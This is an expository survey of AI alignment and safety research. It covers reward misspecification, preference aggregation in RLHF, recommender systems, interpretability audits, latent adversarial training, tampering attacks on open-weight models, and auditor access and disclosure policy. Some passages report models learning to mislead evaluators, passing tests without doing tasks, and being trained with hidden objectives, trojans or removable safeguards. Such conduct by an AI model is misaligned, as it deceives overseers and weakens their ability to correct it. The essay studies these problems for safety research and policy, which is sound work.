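The paper's example is a recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos that users see. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of their four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose no score can fall below zero and the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly, it passes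 through 5 for each attribute, which gives the best possible total of 20. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The second result gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs, which are both common, help to produce this condition. If the minimum of an omitted attribute is also low enough, optimisation eventually takes utility below any chosen level, whichever J attributes the proxy includes. But the theorem describes where optimisation ends up, so a system that stops early may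 only increase utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list those attributes. The other is to keep updating the proxy. The designer includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, lets the machine improve them for a while, then chooses again. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right choice at first, but once all four scores reach 5, the designer should stop the system. Updating the proxy works only if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't resist the update.

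Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. If each new proxy pairs the attributes with the highest and lowest returns and the machine holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. But the designer must know which attributes matter most at each step, including those that are hard to measure. I think this is the remedies' weakest assumption, since community well-being was missing from the original proxy because it is extremely hard to measure.

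### One reward for many people

The examples so far have involved one principal, but developers who use RLHF usually pool comparisons from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects those comparisons but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or the standard the rater was told to apply.

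The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that people choose response a over response b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u is the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank A over B over C, and 40 per cent rank B over C over A. A gets 0.6 of the votes against each of the others, so its score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, for a total of 1.4, and C's total is only 0.4. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and A would win if C weren't an option.

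B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But raters can change the result by lying. If a little over a third of the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's score drops below 1.2 and A wins.

Comparisons also record which option people prefer but not by how much. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly. Average utility across all users would be higher if the chatbot mentioned them. The authors prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, although the usual method ranks options correctly if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every option.

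Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests raters disagreed or applied different standards. The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged half the response pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to bypass a chatbot's safety training. They also measured how often it agreed with raters about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

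| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ordinary scoring | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the bottom 1 per cent point of its predicted range, much the same caution that kept the robot out of the lava. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. A second version of the method, which assumes the scores follow a normal distribution, improved less, to 20.3 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

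### Principals who compete

People also have an incentive to lie when a machine learns by watching them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends CIRL to a robot that serves several people and maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. Each person still wants the robot to serve their own wishes, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

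The paper applies a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. When people's demonstrations matter little to them compared with what the robot does later, any deterministic method that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do must either let one person decide or allow at most two outcomes. In a simulated grid, a person could gain by misrepresenting their preferences in a demonstration when the other person wanted something very different.

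This incentive is weaker when people lose reward by giving false demonstrations. Suppose people operate the robot themselves and receive the reward for what they do. If someone's favourite action is worth 0.5 and the next best is worth 0.4, they lose at least 0.1 with each false demonstration. If the robot then acts once on what it has learned, they can gain at most 0.5 by misleading it, so more than five false demonstrations are never worthwhile. In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give a method of this kind that gets around Gibbard's theorem. However, a person who rates a chatbot's answers loses almost nothing by lying and may influence many later answers, so the remedy is hard to apply to RLHF.

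### Minority views in language models

Even if a reward model represented everyone fairly, the next step of training could still make a model almost never give the answer a minority prefers. RLHF usually penalises a model for departing from its original behaviour, with a strength set by a number β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of people prefer one of two answers, the best policy under this objective gives that answer with probability proportional to its original probability times p^(1/β). Suppose 80 per cent prefer the first answer, the original model was equally likely to give either, and β is 0.1, a typical value. People prefer the first answer by 4 to 1, but the best policy gives it by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

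The penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues control each effect with a separate setting. With the right value, the answers match the 80/20 split, apart from the influence of the original model. But too much variety lowers quality, and the best results came from settings between the usual one and the one that gives exact proportionality.

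The method also beat a standard training method by 10 per cent on the hardest grade-school mathematics problems when the model had 128 attempts at each, but the standard method did better on easy and medium problems. Proportionality isn't always the right aim, because some disagreement is only noise. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one dataset used in the study, and researchers think much of this was random error.

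It is also hard to tell whether a finished model represents anyone in particular. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined the surveys that researchers use to decide which culture's values a model shares, testing five models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking the model to reply with a number instead of the full text, often shifted its answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

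Agreement with a culture on one or two dimensions, such as individualism, also poorly predicted agreement on the rest, for both people and models. The researchers could not reliably prompt a model to answer like people from a given country. Even with an optimised prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another.

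An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries and found that the model favoured some over others when forced to choose, but always chose a neutral option when they offered one. This undermines the claim that such preferences show deeply held values, but it doesn't prove that the model would treat people equally if it had to choose. Khan and colleagues don't dismiss such surveys as worthless, but they recommend that researchers register their tests in advance and try to disprove their own findings.

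The model being trained can also distort the feedback itself. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that if a model's better answers also contain some bias, RLHF can amplify that bias, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not why.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have both problems at a very large scale. Platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, which is easy to measure and brings in revenue. But people may click on things they wouldn't, on reflection, want to see more of, and a ranking can affect people who never use the platform. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, treats these as problems for social scientists and policymakers as well as engineers.

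A recommender can also change what its users want. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. They proposed that designers estimate such shifts before deployment and penalise the unwanted ones. This is a problem for any method that learns a reward from behaviour, since the system can influence the behaviour it learns from.

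The best test of alternatives so far comes from a team that includes Hadfield-Menell. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition:

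- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also lowered posts with insults or moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
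- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible and ideologically diverse news sources.

The main result pools all five. Over six months, they reduced an index of affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party's supporters, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. An earlier experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), reported an effect after one week equal to about three years of growth.

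Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, but it fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. The results therefore show that a platform can sometimes reduce polarisation without losing engagement. The team found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reports that only two of the five rankings, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", individually had statistically significant effects on polarisation. The study was too small to show which of the five worked best. The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and because people who post would adapt to the new incentives. These predictions are reasonable, but the experiment didn't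 test them. The sample also leaned Democratic, and responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last as people dropped out. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

Participants also reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. A designer who counts only users' satisfaction would reject these rankings, while one who cares about hostility between parties might accept the slightly worse experience. That choice depends on whose wishes count, which more data can't settle. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, researchers who ran a separate experiment on feeds ask which values platforms should support and note that platforms now optimise for engagement because it is best for business.

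One answer is to let users decide. Members of the Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create their own feeds. This works well for choices that affect only the person making them, but political hostility also affects people who had no say in the feed. The most hostile users may also be the least likely to choose a feed that reduces their hostility.

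## If training cannot guarantee alignment, how can outsiders check a model?

RLHF became the standard way to make chatbots behave as people want. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list 23 problems with it and sort nearly all of them by the training step where they arise: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the AI system (the policy) to score well on that model. They call 13 tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with them. The other ten are fundamental, so developers have to avoid them by using another method or compensate with other safeguards.

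Human feedback has both tractable and fundamental problems. In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object it was meant to grasp. The survey classes this problem as tractable, and a second camera angle would probably have helped. A fundamental problem is that people can't judge difficult work well. In another study, people who checked a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

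Four of the five problems with reward models are fundamental, including that a single score cannot represent people who disagree with each other. The fifth, that reward models are expensive to test, is tractable. Developers usually test one by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results, so the same human blind spots affect both the training and the test. One fundamental problem with policies is that a system can learn the wrong goal from perfectly correct rewards. A tractable one is that a model's answers lose variety. Slocum and colleagues later reduced this loss by adding a separate setting to control variety.

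Later work has confirmed the survey's warning that models can learn to mislead evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, people wrongly approved incorrect answers more often, by about 24 per cent on a reading task and 18 per cent on a programming task, although the model had become no better at either. The survey's description of training is more out of date, because developers now train models on mathematics and code largely with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks don't rely on a hurried human evaluator, but tests are still a proxy, and models have learned to pass them without doing the task.

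Casper and colleagues recommend using several safeguards that fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful output in ten. If their failures are independent, one harmful output in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same outputs, one in ten does. They concede that independent safeguards may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning in general. They also want developers to tell the public or auditors how they chose their evaluators, how they handled disagreement and what their safety tests found.

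### Do interpretability tools find real faults?

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, could provide one such safeguard. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell surveyed more than 300 works and sorted the methods by the part of the network they explain, such as single neurons or larger subnetworks. They wanted researchers to test these methods on practical tasks like finding bugs. In a 2023 essay series, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Casper argued more bluntly that researchers often judged an explanation by whether it looked plausible and rarely showed that a tool helped with anything an engineer needed to do.

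Casper, Li and colleagues then built a test of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the classifier give a particular wrong label whenever a picture contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch, a visual style or an everyday object. Because the researchers knew every trigger, they could check whether a tool revealed it.

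The team first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier. These often failed even on pictures containing the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't normally have. The team then tested seven tools that generate pictures of what a network responds to, along with two new variants of the best one. People looked at the generated pictures and tried to pick the trigger from a list. With the best single tool, they chose correctly only about half the time, even though the researchers had chosen these flaws because people could recognise them.

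The best reply so far comes from a similar exercise with a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One successful technique used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into components that people can often label.

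This meets Casper's demand for a useful task, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability itself, because searching the training data also revealed the objective. One team's failure is also limited evidence about what querying can achieve.

### Latent adversarial training

Developers often look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to handle them. This is adversarial training, and it tends to leave the failures that nobody looked for. Latent adversarial training instead disturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and trains the model to behave well anyway. If f stands for the layers before the disturbance and g for the layers after it, the training problem is

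min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

Here x is an input, y is the desired output and L measures how far the model's output is from y. The inner step finds the disturbance δ, of size at most ε, that increases L the most. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce L under that disturbance. The hope is that even if only a very strange input would trigger a fault, the internal state behind the fault is close to an ordinary one, so training can reach that state without the input.

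Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). It usually protected against unfamiliar attacks and performed on normal data better than ordinary adversarial training did. The designer still has to choose ε, and a model trained to withstand larger disturbances generally loses some accuracy. Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues aimed the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours in language models. Their version resisted jailbreaks better than a strong earlier defence and used far less computing power.

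### Safeguards that users can remove

These results concern people who can only send a model inputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change it, so a safeguard has to survive further training.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model so that the model can't misuse it. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model passed its creators' test, but it answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original model, and its internal representations held comparable knowledge. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects.

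Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for harmful abilities in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A few steps of further training undid the best unlearning methods they tested. They also found that a model's resistance to tampering helped predict its resistance to attack prompts they had held back, and that the resulting estimates were cautious. An auditor who can modify a model may therefore learn something about how well it would resist attacks that nobody has invented yet.

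*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, both deliberate and accidental, and scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its abilities poses little threat. Every model's highest compliance score was above 0.74. Even harmless further training weakened the safeguards.

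Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model with added defences, including latent adversarial training, and most did little better than the original. The defence that reduced the worst score most, by 0.12, also cut the untampered model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, in one case reducing the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, gave similar results.

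A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, screen the data that customers use for further training, and correct faults. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, and it can't recall the copies. Before publishing the weights, a developer should therefore ask what the model could do without its safeguards.

*TamperBench* tested only defences that train a model to refuse. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to give longer-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much harmful retraining as models with earlier defences. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering needs to be combined with other safeguards.

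There is a cost to keeping weights private, too. Outside researchers could run most of these tests only because they had the weights.

### What an auditor needs to see

Outsiders checking a private model depend on the access its developer allows. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four main types of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
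|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for chosen inputs | Test questions and trial attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Better-guided attacks |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain | Stronger attacks, interpretability, searches for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Tracing faults to decisions made in development |

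They argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so queries can reveal a failure but can't establish that none exists. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient, even if the public can only query the model. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working with open models. White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to check that a chatbot doesn't pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't, but access to the activations lets the auditor train a classifier to detect a user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the chatbot may not be encoding the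 user's politics at all. This is better evidence than the conversations, but the classifier may also fail because it is too simple.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. For example, if they learn that the people who rated a model's answers came from an unrepresentative group, they know which biases to look for. Casper and colleagues' last premise is that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives a system undeserved trust and may become the standard that regulators adopt. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access.

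Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. The paper offers three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** The developer runs the auditor's tests on its own servers and returns the results. Some results would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so someone has to rule on disputed requests.
- **Physical:** Auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.
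- **Legal:** Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules bind auditors, as they do in finance. The authors add that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Another objection is that outsiders don't need to look inside a model. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more moderate case for black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box tests record how a system behaves, work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since neither supports auditing with less than black-box access and both allow for more. They differ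 mainly over how often an audit needs more.

### Access in late 2026

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the known outside audits of leading private models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Anthropic has since begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Syzov adds that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

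METR had already spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team studied internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. An outsider who could only query the models could not have studied most of this evidence.

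The public saw much less, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up AI development elsewhere. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but readers can't check how the evidence led to those conclusions. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged Anthropic's redactions to another report justified on balance. The 2024 audit paper concentrates on keeping secrets from leaking through auditors, and discusses less fully how the public can judge an audit when the evidence is secret.

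METR has at least shown that it will disagree with a company it reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But METR relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, and a company could withdraw both.

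Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. A company could also hire an auditor on time but allow only black-box access.

### Making developers disclose

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, and they may prefer not to look for faults they would then have to report. In *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation for AI Systems* (2022), Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose a remedy from the law of incomplete contracts. Courts fill gaps in contracts with default rules. A penalty default is a rule that the better-informed party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to disclose what it knows.

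The standard example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill's crankshaft broke, and a carrier was late delivering it to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one, which kept the mill idle longer. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the miller hadn't told the carrier what a delay would cost. This rule gives a customer with a lot at stake a reason to say so beforehand, so that the carrier can charge more or take more care. A similar default for AI would be harsh on a company that stays silent, and the company could improve its position by disclosing likely harms and reducing them before release. This works only if staying silent leaves a company worse off than disclosing, and if someone can tell a full disclosure from a partial one, so a regulator would still need auditors with good access.

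Without such pressure, developers disclose little. In 2025, Casper, Bailey and colleagues published the first AI Agent Index, which covered 67 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision). Developers had published a safety policy for only 19.4 per cent of them, and the results of an external safety evaluation for fewer than 10 per cent. Staufer and colleagues published the latest edition in 2026, covering 30 prominent agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Because the researchers selected agents differently for the two editions, the figures don't show whether disclosure is improving.

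In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue against requiring strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. Companies hold much of that evidence, and a high standard of proof directs attention to risks that are already easy to measure. They compare the current debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation. They propose 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, such as making developers document their systems and report on their risks.

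People who want more evidence before regulating reply that premature rules also do harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that existing research couldn't establish how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of older technology such as web search. If they add little, restricting them would give up the benefits of open research for almost no gain in safety. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Hossain and colleagues note that leading developers have since warned that their private models may be reaching dangerous levels of ability, and that open-weight models are only months behind.

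The two sides partly agree. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani and colleagues, also recommends that governments require more transparency and protect independent researchers. They still disagree about whether to impose burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing weights, while the evidence is incomplete. Waiting makes more sense if the evidence will become public, but only Anthropic and METR have seen some of the best existing evidence on the pace of AI research.
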